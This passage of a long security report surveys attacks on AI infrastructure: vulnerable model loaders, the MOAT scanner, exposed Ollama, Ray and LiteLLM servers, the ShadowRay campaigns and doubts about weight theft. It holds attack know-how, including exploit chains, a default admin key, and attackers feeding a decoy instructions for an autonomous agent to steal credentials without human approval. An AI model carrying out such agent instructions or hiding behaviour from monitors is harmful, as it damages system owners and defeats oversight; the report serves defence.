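| PyTorch | CVE-2026-24747 | Before 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 | MITRE |
| NeMo | CVE-2025-23304 | Before 2.3.2 | 2.3.2 | Palo Alto Networks |
| NeMo | CVE-2025-23312 to CVE-2025-23315 | Before 2.4.0 | 2.4.0 | AhnLab |
| NeMo | CVE-2025-33212 and CVE-2025-33226 | Before 2.5.3 | 2.5.3 | Vulners |
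| NeMo | CVE-2025-33236 | Before 2.6.1 | 2.6.1 | INCIBE |
| NeMo | CVE-2026-24228 | Before 2.7.3 | 2.7.3 | UAE Cyber Security Council |

A team that wanted each of these NeMo fixes as it came out had to update five times. Other fixes are easy to overlook. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists code injection flaws in two tutorials for Megatron Bridge, another NVIDIA tool. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 0.2.2. The tutorials cover merging and shuffling data, so anyone who copied their code into a data pipeline might still have the flaws after updating the tool.

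CVE-2025-33236 and CVE-2026-24228 each have a severity score of 7.8, which is below the critical level, so a company that patches by score alone would leave them until later. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in how NeMo reads checkpoints, the files that research teams share most. The finder reported the flaw on February 5, 2026, and the advisory came out 160 days later, on July 15.

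Several of the researchers and companies that found these flaws have a commercial interest in warning about them. Palo Alto Networks credits the NeMo discovery to its own scanning product and recommends that product as protection, and Cherny's employer also sells security services. The flaws are real, since NVIDIA and Salesforce confirmed and fixed them, but the security companies' warnings about the danger deserve more caution. As of December 2025, Palo Alto Networks had found no malicious files that used the three flaws it reported.

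### Scanning models before use

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for malware and gives each a safety label. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their six Keras and Skops exploits several weeks after the CVEs became public. Hugging Face labeled three of them "Unsafe". A fourth never got a final label because it remained in one scanner's queue. Hugging Face labeled the other two, both in the Skops format, "Safe", although none of the scanners supported that format.

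The scanners also marked harmless Keras models as unsafe merely because the models contained a Lambda layer, a component that can hold custom code. Users who see enough false alarms may start to ignore real warnings.

Most of these scanners look for known patterns. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, instead run the model and watch its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. Loading a model normally involves only a few kinds of request. Their tool, MOAT, compares each model's behavior with a list of expected actions and flags anything else. The researchers built the lists from 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, plus manual checks.

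This approach can detect an attack without identifying the flaw being exploited. The researchers tested MOAT on 31 exploits, including 23 for eight published CVEs and four for a Keras flaw that was not yet public, and it detected all of them. They had noticed the Keras flaw while observing how harmless models behaved during MOAT's development.

The researchers then collected 88,789 model files from Hugging Face and could load 77,974 without installing extra software. MOAT flagged 23 of these, or about one in 3,400. The researchers inspected the flagged files by hand and confirmed that all were malicious. Some opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the victim's machine.

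None of the 23 was a false alarm, but how many malicious models MOAT missed is unknown because nobody inspected the other files by hand. The experiment tested only loading, so a model that runs malicious code when it answers its first question would have passed. It also excluded files over 16 GiB, including many that AI companies would want to check.

A smaller test used 334 models that came with labels. With those labels slightly adjusted, MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious models, or 26.2 percent. The researchers argued that those 21 posed no threat to the host machine, since 18 only printed a message and the rest failed or did nothing harmful by themselves. When the researchers relabeled the 21 as harmless, MOAT missed none. The relabeling is reasonable for testing whether MOAT detects models that attack their host, but the zero miss rate depends on it.

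The same test helps to explain why people turn safe loading off. PyTorch's weights_only setting blocked all the malicious models, but it also rejected 96 of the 254 harmless ones, or 37.8 percent. Someone who needs one of those models will probably turn the setting off.

MOAT added at most a few seconds per model in tests on a laptop, so a company could scan every outside model before loading it on a machine with private weights. It has no defense against a model that detects the monitoring and hides its malicious behavior until the monitoring ends. The researchers know of no such models so far, but attackers already use this technique in ordinary malware and would have a reason to use it in models if tools like MOAT became common.

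### Old flaws in dependencies

Model loaders are a small part of the code that AI systems run. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers the wider set of Python packages imported by the public code repositories of 52 open-source language models. The study found a total of 890 reported flaws in the 482 packages.

The median time between the first affected release and public disclosure was 56.2 months. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a median of 39 months. This period comes before the exposure window for a known vulnerability. The medians show how long flaws can stay in widely used code before disclosure, but not whether attackers knew about them.

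The study's percentages are easy to mix up because they refer to different groups.

| Finding | Share of what | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 68.9% of flaws fixed before disclosure | All 890 flaws | About 613 |
| 28% fixed after disclosure | All 890 flaws | About 249 |
| 3.1% never fixed | All 890 flaws | About 28 |
| 23.2% affected by known flaws | Version ranges in the repositories' installation files | Not given |
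| 75.8% with at least one affected range | The 33 repositories with installation files | 25 |
| 17.3% with accepted security fixes | All 52 repositories | 9 |

The 3.1 percent is low, so for nearly all of these flaws a user could eventually install a fixed version. When the fix came after disclosure, it took a median of 25 days. The bigger problem is that repositories keep asking for old versions. The Transformers library was the most affected, with flaws in 18 of the 22 versions that repositories specified. (Liu and colleagues give the number of repositories with installation files as 30 in one place and 33 in another, but they base these results on 33.)

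An installation file can ask for one exact version or allow a range, such as version 2.0 or later. In calculating the 23.2 percent, Liu and colleagues counted a range as affected if any version in it had a flaw, even though a fresh installation would normally fetch the newest version allowed. By this count, 28.5 percent of ranges were affected, compared with 19.8 percent of exact versions. The figure for exact versions is the better guide to what users get, because anyone who installs from a file that names a flawed version gets that version.

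Few repositories showed signs of regular security work. Only nine had accepted code changes that fixed a vulnerability, and most of those changes updated a dependency. The median update came 11 days after the fixed package was released, and the slowest took 502 days. These figures understate the delay because they exclude repositories that never updated.

The number of flaws reported in a package depends partly on how hard people look for them, so a package with none may be safe or may not have been checked. TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the automation tool Ansible account for 632 of the 890 flaws. In 2021, the peak year, 200 of the 239 reported flaws were in TensorFlow. TensorFlow is large and complicated, but it also belongs to Google and attracts many researchers. Keras's safe mode had no CVEs until people examined it closely, and then it had several within a year.

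Most of the 890 flaws also wouldn't help a thief much. The largest group, 262 flaws, can crash a program or make it unavailable. Liu and colleagues class 108, about an eighth of the total, as code execution, information exposure or directory traversal (reading files outside the permitted folder). Some memory errors can also lead to code execution, so the number useful for theft is probably higher.

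Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the repositories' code uses the flawed part of a package. A repository may import a library for one harmless function, and an attacker may then be unable to reach the flaw. Their sample is also public code, much of it for older models. An AI company may run newer versions, or older ones that it has patched itself, and its installation files are usually private.

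## Internet scans and decoy servers

An installation file shows which version of a package its author asked for, but not whether anyone runs that version where an attacker can reach it. Internet scans provide better evidence of that. Researchers connect to large numbers of addresses, note which ones respond like AI software, and sometimes check which version is running and whether a stranger can use it. Other researchers set up decoy servers and record what visitors try.

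### How a scan works

Much of the evidence concerns Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machine. A normal installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but many tutorials tell users to open it to other devices, and the standard command for its Docker container also opens it. Because Ollama has no built-in login, anyone on the internet can then use the server unless a firewall blocks the connection.

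For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily from February 14, 2025, to February 13, 2026, and have results for all but three days. Each day they tried every address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, on port 11434, the numbered channel that Ollama uses by default. If the reply looked like Ollama's, they requested the server's list of models and its version number, which Ollama provides without a password.

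Other researchers start from existing records. For *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (September 1, 2025), Cisco searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for machines whose responses on port 11434 identified them as Ollama. For *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr, of the security company Intruder, searched the public logs of website certificates for names such as "ai." and "llm.", which led to about a million services. This method misses servers with less obvious names. Intruder's findings also appeared in The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026).

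To test whether a server requires authentication, a scanner sends it a harmless request. Cisco sent a short prompt with a known answer, such as "4". A correct answer shows that strangers can use the model, while an error code of 401 or 403 shows that the server requires credentials. A missing response is harder to interpret, because the server may have no working model or may respond too slowly. In *Ollama Drama* (2025), Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, sent two questions to each of 10,600 Ollama servers. About 1,500 answered at least one, but the others may have had no login either.

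### Where scans go wrong

Some of the servers that internet scans find are decoys. Censys initially found Ollama on 21,100 hosts, more than half of them on a single Amazon network. Over 70 percent of the hosts on that network offered 49 or more services, which is implausible for a real server. On the next largest network outside Amazon, no host offered more than 26. Censys excluded every host with more than 45 services, which cut the total to 10,600.

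That rule only catches decoys that imitate many services at once. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a decoy that imitates only Ollama. One version can do simple arithmetic, so it would probably pass a test like Cisco's without running a model.

Scans can also count the same machine more than once. Internet providers often change their customers' addresses, and a home server that gets a new address every week would appear as 52 servers in a year's total. Xu and colleagues saw 26.4 percent of the addresses they recorded on only one day, and the median address on five days. Some of these servers were probably short experiments, but others may have been old servers at new addresses. The total also changes if a scan counts services instead of addresses. According to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026), Censys counted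 12,520 services using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, on 8,758 addresses.

Scans also miss servers. More than a quarter of the Ollama servers in Censys's data used a port other than 11434, so a scan of that port alone would not have found them.

A server may also be public on purpose. Marr found many support chatbots that companies had evidently built for visitors to their websites. Other software is reachable but has a login page. Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2 percent, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which usually requires credentials before the web server shows anything. Many applications instead have their own login page, which a test for the gate could miss, so the other 98 percent were not necessarily open to everyone.

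Marr found that the share of servers open to strangers varied widely with the software. Of more than 5,200 Ollama servers, 1,652 answered a "Hello" sent without logging in. Authentication was missing from only 24 of more than 12,000 installations of Open WebUI, a web page for chatting with models, and from 92 of more than 2,650 installations of Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. Marr compares the Ollama result, 31 percent, with Cisco's earlier 18 percent and sees an upward trend. The comparison is weak because Marr queried only servers that listed a model, while most of Cisco's had none running.

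A login also gives little protection if the password is publicly known. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz tested 3,074 exposed gateways running the LiteLLM software and found that 294 accepted the example administrator key "sk-1234".

### Why the counts differ by a factor of more than 100

The largest count of Ollama servers comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys that found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days (The Hacker News, January 2026). *ShadowRay 2.0*, written by Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) for the security company Oligo, counted more than 230,000 servers running Ray, the distributed-computing framework. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports an even larger total across 15 kinds of software.

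| Source | Date or period | What the number covers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Ollama servers found through Shodan | 1,139 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Ollama hosts on any port, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| Xu and colleagues | February 13, 2026 | Ollama addresses on the default port | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues | 362 days to February 2026 | All different addresses seen in that time | 152,137 |
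| SentinelLABS | 293 days, reported January 2026 | All different Ollama hosts seen in that time | 175,108 |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | November 2025 | Ray servers, including some decoys | More than 230,000 |
| Paganini | September 2026 | AI endpoints found by Mysterium VPN | 36,769 |
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | May 2025 | Language-model services in 15 frameworks | 320,102 |

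SentinelLABS's count is 154 times Cisco's, although both cover Ollama servers. Xu and colleagues found a daily average of 13,254 addresses, which is about 12 times Cisco's count and about one-thirteenth of SentinelLABS's total. SentinelLABS's total exceeds that average mostly because it adds up different hosts seen over 293 days, many of which had disappeared by the end. SentinelLABS saw 36 percent of its hosts only once. About 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the observations, and that number is a better guide than the total to how many servers an attacker could find on a given day.

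Cisco's tool searched Shodan, so it could find only servers that Shodan had already indexed and identified as running Ollama. It found over 1,000 in the first ten minutes and few after that, so it may have reached a limit on search results. A year later, Elzer and colleagues cited nearly 20,000 Ollama servers on Shodan.

Oligo counted servers running different software, Ray, and its count is less certain. Lumelsky and Elbaz give more than 230,000 in one place and over 200,000 in another, and their charts come from Shodan. They say that some of the servers are decoys and that only "a portion" have been confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. If decoys were as common as in Censys's data, the real number would be about half as large. Mysterium VPN's count of all AI endpoints is less than a sixth of Oligo's count for Ray alone, which suggests that the two used very different definitions or filters.

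### How many exposed servers have known flaws

Researchers publish totals more often than the share of servers with known flaws. Marr, however, reports that over 90 percent of sampled installations of one AI tool had serious known vulnerabilities. A week later, none of the installations had the patch for a newly discovered remote code execution flaw in the tool. Marr doesn't name the tool or give the sample size, so the result can't be generalized to all AI software.

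Xu and colleagues checked whether servers with outdated versions of Ollama ever got the fix. For five CVEs, only between 0.43 and 2.90 percent of the addresses that ran a version below the fixed one later ran a fixed version. Versions across the population improved mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones arrived with different software.

These percentages probably understate how many owners update. Scans can't detect an upgrade at an address that appears for only one day, and an owner who replaces a cloud machine or changes address before updating counts as having left. Still, the median Ollama version remained visible for 114 days, compared with five for the median address. Outdated versions therefore outlast the individual servers that run them, and an attacker with an exploit for an old version can keep finding new targets.

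A version number is also imperfect evidence, because the owner may have blocked the flawed function and a decoy can report any version. Ray's version doesn't help with CVE-2023-48022, the flaw behind the ShadowRay attacks, because no release fixes it. A scanner has to check whether Ray accepts jobs from strangers. Ollama's lack of a login also has an identifier, CVE-2025-63389, so even a fully updated Ollama server counts as vulnerable if anyone on the internet can use it.

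### What visitors to decoy servers want

In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up an internet decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. Most visitors looked for usable models, tried stolen access keys or searched for configuration files, which often contain more keys.

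One group sent Symantec's decoy the complete instructions for an AI agent, along with about 74 tools, expecting a real model to carry them out. The agent was supposed to scan for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. A day later, someone at a different address asked the decoy to decode a script that would install mining software. The decoy recorded both requests and ran neither. The senders wanted a model to do their work at its owner's expense and would have had little use for a copy of its weights.

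Elzer and colleagues ran four decoy servers, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university, from June 29 to September 20, 2026. They recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 IP addresses. Most of the traffic was meant to identify the server and list its models. A smaller part consisted of attempts to misuse the model-management functions, read files outside the permitted folders, run commands or install cryptocurrency miners.

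Request totals are a poor measure of how many people are attacking. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the four decoys' total. These decoys received an average of about 104 requests per address, while Symantec's average was at most about 13. Many of the requests may have come from researchers running scans like those described above.

Decoy servers run by the company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. The company linked the attacks to a marketplace that resold stolen access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. The attackers used Shodan and Censys to find targets, and attempts began within hours of a server appearing in their search results.

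Decoys probably miss the more careful attackers. The operator of NadMesh, a network of hijacked machines that searches for AI services, automatically avoids any target that returns no result after ten infection attempts. A thief looking for a particular company's weights would also have no reason to attack a generic decoy.

### From an exposed server to valuable weights

An exposed server accepts connections from the internet. It is vulnerable if a visitor can misuse it, through a flaw or a missing login, and compromised once somebody has done so. Few scans establish whether servers have been compromised. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* describes an exception. The news site Cybernews found 98 Open WebUI servers without authentication and signs that attackers had already compromised 45 of them. The malware mined cryptocurrency and stole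 credentials. Another 33 servers had errors, which the article describes as signs of compromise in one place and as configuration problems in another. The 45 are nearly half of a small group with no protection, so applying that share to all exposed AI servers would greatly exaggerate the damage.

A compromised server may hold no weights worth stealing. SentinelLABS found that the most common models were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which anyone can download. In Censys's data, about 87 percent of the running models took up 10 GB or less, and about 0.35 percent took up more than 100 GB. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at a reported 865 GB, would be in the second group.

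A small model can still be valuable to its owner, for example if a company has fine-tuned it on private records. Cisco noticed that the least common model names seemed to belong to self-trained or customized models, and that some names identified the owner. Ollama's own functions can send a model's weights to a remote registry, so a visitor who controls such a registry may be able to copy a private model from an open server without exploiting a bug.

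On most of these servers, computing power, credentials and private data are probably worth more to an intruder than the weights. Marr found 518 models that were really connections to well-known commercial ones, so a visitor could use them at the owner's expense but could not get the weights. Other servers exposed users' conversations or displayed access keys in plain text. Wiz showed in tests that an intruder could use an open LiteLLM gateway to reach the owner's cloud account, and from there perhaps stored checkpoints and datasets.

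AI companies normally keep their training clusters on private networks, where internet scans can't reach them. Of the systems in the published counts, exposed Ray servers are the most similar to these clusters, since teams use Ray to run training jobs. Lumelsky and Elbaz say many of these servers belong to startups, research labs and cloud-hosted AI projects. One compromised cluster had a terabyte of memory, enough to hold the weights of a very large model, but the attackers they observed there mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency.

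## Recorded attacks on AI systems through published flaws

Fewer reports describe break-ins on machines that companies were using for AI work than attacks on decoy servers, which hold nothing real to steal. The earliest large case on company machines involved Ray.

### Why Ray ran strangers' commands

Developers use Ray to train and run models that are too big for one machine by spreading the work across a cluster. Users submit work through the Jobs API, which shares a network port with the cluster's web dashboard. A researcher might send the command "python train.py", but the API accepts any command and Ray runs it on the cluster. Until late 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who had sent a command, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run commands on the cluster.

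In late 2023, Bishop Fox, Protect AI and Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, which maintains it. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1 but disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which is the missing check in the Jobs API. That flaw has a severity score of 9.8.

Anyscale argued that the open API was a feature because Ray is supposed to run the code users send it. The company told users in Ray's documentation to keep clusters inside a controlled network. It agreed that Ray should have a login eventually, but put off adding one because the work was complicated and could break existing installations.

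This is a reasonable position for a cluster that only trusted colleagues can reach, but many users didn't know their security depended on that restriction. Oligo Security found that many published templates for installing Ray in the cloud made the dashboard listen on every network interface, which could expose it to the internet. Industry experts its researchers consulted hadn't heard of the Jobs API or the CVE.

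The dispute also made the flaw harder to find. A CVE record can be labeled "disputed" when the parties disagree about whether the issue is a security flaw, and many scanners skip such records. Google's database of open-source flaws left this one out at first. A company could install every Ray update, get a clean scan, and still have a cluster that ran commands from anyone.

### The first ShadowRay campaign

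In March 2024, Oligo Security published evidence that attackers were using the flaw, which it named ShadowRay. The first cryptocurrency miner its researchers noticed dated from February 21, 2024. The earlier start date, September 5, 2023, is inferred from internet records showing that an IP address involved in the attack had been accepting connections on the relevant port since that day. An open port makes an earlier break-in possible but doesn't prove one. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, but it relies on Oligo's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

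The researchers refer at one point to thousands of compromised servers and at another to hundreds of compromised clusters. Both may be right, since a cluster can contain many machines. They estimate that the computing equipment that "might have been compromised" was worth almost a billion dollars. The most expensive machine they priced costs $858,480 a year to rent, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of them for a year. The victims probably lost far less than the equipment was worth.

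The researchers could read the attackers' commands in Ray's history of submitted jobs. The evidence that the attackers stole computing power is strong. They installed several kinds of mining software, and one of their accounts ranked 148th of 3,216 in a mining pool, where miners combine their work and share the proceeds. They also repeatedly ran a command that prints a machine's password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack. Other jobs opened reverse shells.

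Ray clusters used for training usually have access to datasets and models, either on disk or in cloud storage. On the compromised machines, the researchers found credentials for production databases, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. They also found Hugging Face tokens that let the holder overwrite existing models, so an attacker could have replaced a company's weights with altered ones. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights.

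Oligo Security describes this information as leaked. Its examples show that attackers could have read the information and did read the password hashes. The examples don't show that anyone copied a model or a dataset.

### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported a second campaign through the same flaw, which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers were new, and one of them used the name IronErn440. They had automated most of the work:

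1. They sent dashboards across the internet a job that made the server contact an address they controlled. Each contact identified a server that would run their commands.
2. A further job counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and claimed 60 percent of them. The owner's work could continue on the rest, so the theft was less obvious.
3. Ray's own scheduler then ran the attackers' program on every machine in the cluster. They needed no second exploit for lateral movement.
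4. A scheduled task fetched the latest version of the malware from the code-hosting site GitLab every 15 minutes.
5. Compromised clusters searched for more open dashboards and attacked those too.

Several groups were competing for the same machines, and their scripts shut down one another's miners. GitLab removed IronErn440's account on November 5. By November 10 the attackers had moved to GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them on November 17, they opened a new account within two hours.

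The figure of 230,000 exposed Ray servers mentioned earlier comes from the same report and is easily mistaken for a count of compromised servers. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* gives the number correctly but adds that many servers belonging to startups and research organizations "have been compromised in this campaign". Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote only that many of the exposed servers belonged to such organizations, and they gave no total for compromised servers.

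The attackers again took computing power. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent. They also copied credentials that gave them full control of a production database.

This campaign also provides the clearest evidence that attackers reached private weights. Some compromised machines held companies' own models, including a PyTorch weight file in pickle format. One server was connected to network storage with a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that attackers could steal the models but do not show that they did. The attackers probably had enough time to copy the archive. At one gigabit per second, copying 240 GB takes about 32 minutes, and one of their reverse shells was open for 22 hours.

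The two researchers also say the 240 GB archive would expand to petabytes. That is hard to believe, because even one petabyte is more than 4,000 times that size, and weight files usually compress poorly.

### What Ray has changed

Three days after that report, Anyscale announced a built-in login for Ray 2.52.0 in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025). All the machines and users of a cluster share one secret token, and Ray rejects requests without it. Saglam describes the lack of authentication, previously called a feature, as a missing layer in Ray's security.

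Saglam also wrote that the login would be "opt-out", which normally means on by default, but users had to turn it on. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists having the login off by default as a flaw, CVE-2025-34351. In a later post about another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, Anyscale still called the login opt-in and recommended enabling it.

According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default when a program starts a new cluster on its own machine. In that version, someone who starts a head node by hand without a token gets only a warning, and the cluster runs unprotected. Version 2.61 turns the login on by default for every cluster, about three years after Anyscale learned of the flaw. According to Ray's development documentation, a head node without a token then won't start unless the operator has explicitly disabled the login.

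Requiring a token would have stopped both campaigns as reported, because the attackers sent their jobs without any credentials. A token does less against an intruder already inside the company. It doesn't expire, Ray stores it as plain text in a file, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Anyone who copies it can use the whole cluster. Ray's maintainers still say tokens are no substitute for a controlled network.

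### Attacks on LiteLLM gateways

The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM used flaws that already had patches. A LiteLLM gateway can serve models from many providers, so it often stores the access keys for all of them.

Users can connect LiteLLM to tools through the Model Context Protocol and test a connection before saving it. The test request includes the command that starts the tool's server. Because of CVE-2026-42271, a flaw that became public in April 2026, LiteLLM ran any command it received in this request. An attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key, but any low-level user's key was enough. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed that an attacker could get past the login and run commands without a key by also exploiting CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM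 uses.

Brandefense, a security company, rates the severity of the two flaws at 8.8 and 6.5. Neither is critical by itself, but together they let a stranger take over the gateway. LiteLLM 1.83.7 and Starlette 1.0.1 contain the fixes. CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its KEV catalog on June 8 and gave federal agencies until June 22 to deal with it.

Microsoft (2026) published the most detailed account of such an attack on August 26, in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*. Its researchers are highly confident that the intruder came in through an exposed LiteLLM gateway. They consider the two flaws a likely route but don't claim to have proved it. They reconstruct the attack in this order:

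1. The intruder's code read the gateway's environment variables, picked out model providers' keys, the gateway's master key, passwords and the address and login of its database, and sent them to an outside server. It had three ways of sending data, in case one was blocked.
2. The gateway downloaded and started a program disguised as an ordinary Linux service.
3. That program checked its privileges and looked for rival miners.
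4. It prepared the processor for XMRig, a common mining program, and removed other miners' scheduled tasks.
5. With the stolen database login, the intruder copied records of the models behind the gateway and of the keys issued to its users. The data left in small chunks.
6. The intruder added a login key to a service account and protected the malware's files against deletion.

The database records could contain more provider keys and the addresses where they can be used. If a company runs its own models behind the gateway, the records also show where those models are, which would help an attacker move laterally.

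Microsoft's data on the attack came from a product it sells, whose sensors record which program starts which. A gateway like LiteLLM has little reason to open a command shell or download software, so the earliest useful sign was that it did. Later signs included access to its environment variables, connections to unfamiliar addresses and the processor changes that miners make. An administrator might cause any one of these, so Microsoft advises companies to look for several together. Microsoft gives no dates for the stages and doesn't say which sign first led to an investigation, so its account shows how to recognize such an attack but not how quickly anyone recognized this one.

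### Other break-ins in 2026

The same report describes two more cases, one of which involved RAGFlow, software that lets a language model answer questions from a company's documents. An attacker first made a RAGFlow server fetch an outside address, apparently as a test, and ran code on it several days later. The code altered RAGFlow so that it would pass on any provider key a user later entered. Microsoft's researchers saw no mining software and couldn't determine which flaw the attacker had used.

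Kestra is software that automates workflows such as moving and processing data. Microsoft is highly confident that attackers probably got in through CVE-2026-49869, which let them skip the login. They then created a workflow that ran their commands, installed the cryptocurrency miner XMRig, and collected data from the machine. Kestra had access to the control interface of the machine's container software, so the attackers could read the settings of other containers there. Companies often keep passwords and cloud keys in these settings. A similar setup on a machine that prepares training data might expose the credentials for the dataset's storage.

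LiteLLM's own developers were attacked in October. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the developers found an unfamiliar user account on a gateway they had exposed to the internet. They suspect, but haven't confirmed, that the attacker entered through a recently patched flaw. The gateway's logs contained GitHub access tokens because the coding tool Claude Code sometimes includes a user's token in the text it sends through the gateway. The attacker used the tokens to act through three engineers' accounts, changing LiteLLM's release process, approving the change and deleting records of what had happened.

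The result was a malicious version, 1.107.0, available from the Python package index for 104 minutes on October 21. It stole cloud credentials, login keys and AI providers' keys from anyone who installed it, and tried to read the databases of LiteLLM gateways. If the developers are right, one unpatched gateway put other companies' credentials at risk, including those of companies that had promptly patched their own gateways. Users who installed the newest release immediately, which is usually good practice, were at greatest risk.

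Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports repeated attacks on LiteLLM decoys over that period. Some attackers used CVE-2026-42271 to install a miner. Their command also returned a correct reply so that the connection test appeared to succeed, then deleted the miner's files while the miner kept running. Others used CVE-2026-59822, a login flaw that let a single character work as a key. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* lists versions before 1.84.0 as affected.

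Some of these attackers knew the software well enough to read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, because it isn't stored in a file. They also asked which model was behind the gateway. Wiz suggests the answer helps them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports attackers running their own agents on hijacked AI services, as visitors to Symantec's decoy tried to do.

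Over 48 hours around Christmas 2025, GreyNoise recorded 1,688 sessions from a campaign that tried to make decoy Ollama servers contact outside addresses. It concluded that the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters rather than criminals.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the break-ins to real systems. The fifth column lists what attackers could have reached, and the last column lists only what the reports give evidence that they took.

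| Case | Flaw | Patch available | First known attack | Within reach | Shown taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay | CVE-2023-48022 | No | February 2024, perhaps September 2023 | Models, datasets, many kinds of credentials | Computing power, password hashes |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | CVE-2023-48022 | No; optional login from November 2025 | November 2025, perhaps September 2024 | Private weights, 240 GB archive, cloud credentials | Computing power, database credentials |
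| LiteLLM gateway | Probably CVE-2026-42271 with CVE-2026-48710 | Yes | June 2026 or earlier for CVE-2026-42271 | Providers' keys, gateway database | Gateway secrets, database records, computing power |
| RAGFlow server | Unknown | Unknown | August 2026 or earlier | Providers' keys entered after the break-in | Probably some of those keys |
| Kestra server | Probably CVE-2026-49869 | Not given | August 2026 or earlier | Secrets of other containers | Computing power, data from the machine |
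| LiteLLM's own gateway | A recently patched flaw, unconfirmed | Yes, if the suspicion is right | October 2026 | Logs, release process | GitHub tokens |

### Whether anyone copied the weights

No report in the table shows an attacker copying model weights or a training dataset. Most of the attackers probably weren't looking for them. The scripts that investigators describe count processors, search for credentials and remove rival miners, but don't look for model files. Mining earns money from the first hour, and the marketplace Techzine describes shows that stolen access sells quickly. But a thief who copied a model from one of the medical or video-analytics companies hit in the first ShadowRay campaign would have to find a buyer who knew how to use it.

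Investigators could see the least on systems that held private weights. On the Ray clusters, they relied heavily on job histories and on what was still running. A job history shows the command that opened a reverse shell, but not what somebody typed into the shell afterwards or how much data left the network. Microsoft's sensors recorded far more, but on a gateway, which normally holds no weights, so the absence of weight theft from Microsoft's account is weak evidence of what happens on a training cluster.

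The reports also over-represent attackers who are easy to notice. Rankiteo's *LiteLLM* relays an analysis by the security company Darktrace of another gateway break-in, which went unnoticed until mining caused unusual network traffic. An intruder who copied a model without installing a miner would have been harder to notice, and the RAGFlow case shows that some attackers don't use miners. Others remove evidence, as the attacker did with LiteLLM's release records.

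Reports from outside researchers are unlikely to settle the question, because most of the evidence would be in the victims' records. The owner of the 240 GB archive, for example, could check whether a similar amount of data left its network while the attackers had access, if it kept traffic logs from that time.

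## Confirmed losses compared with web-service breaches

A victim's records can show what an intruder took, and a few organizations have published what theirs contain. But the two best-known losses of model weights happened because people who already had the files passed them on, not because an intruder took them.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 GB at two bytes each. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept making new ones. Meta has not publicly named the leaker, but somebody with approved access most likely shared the files.

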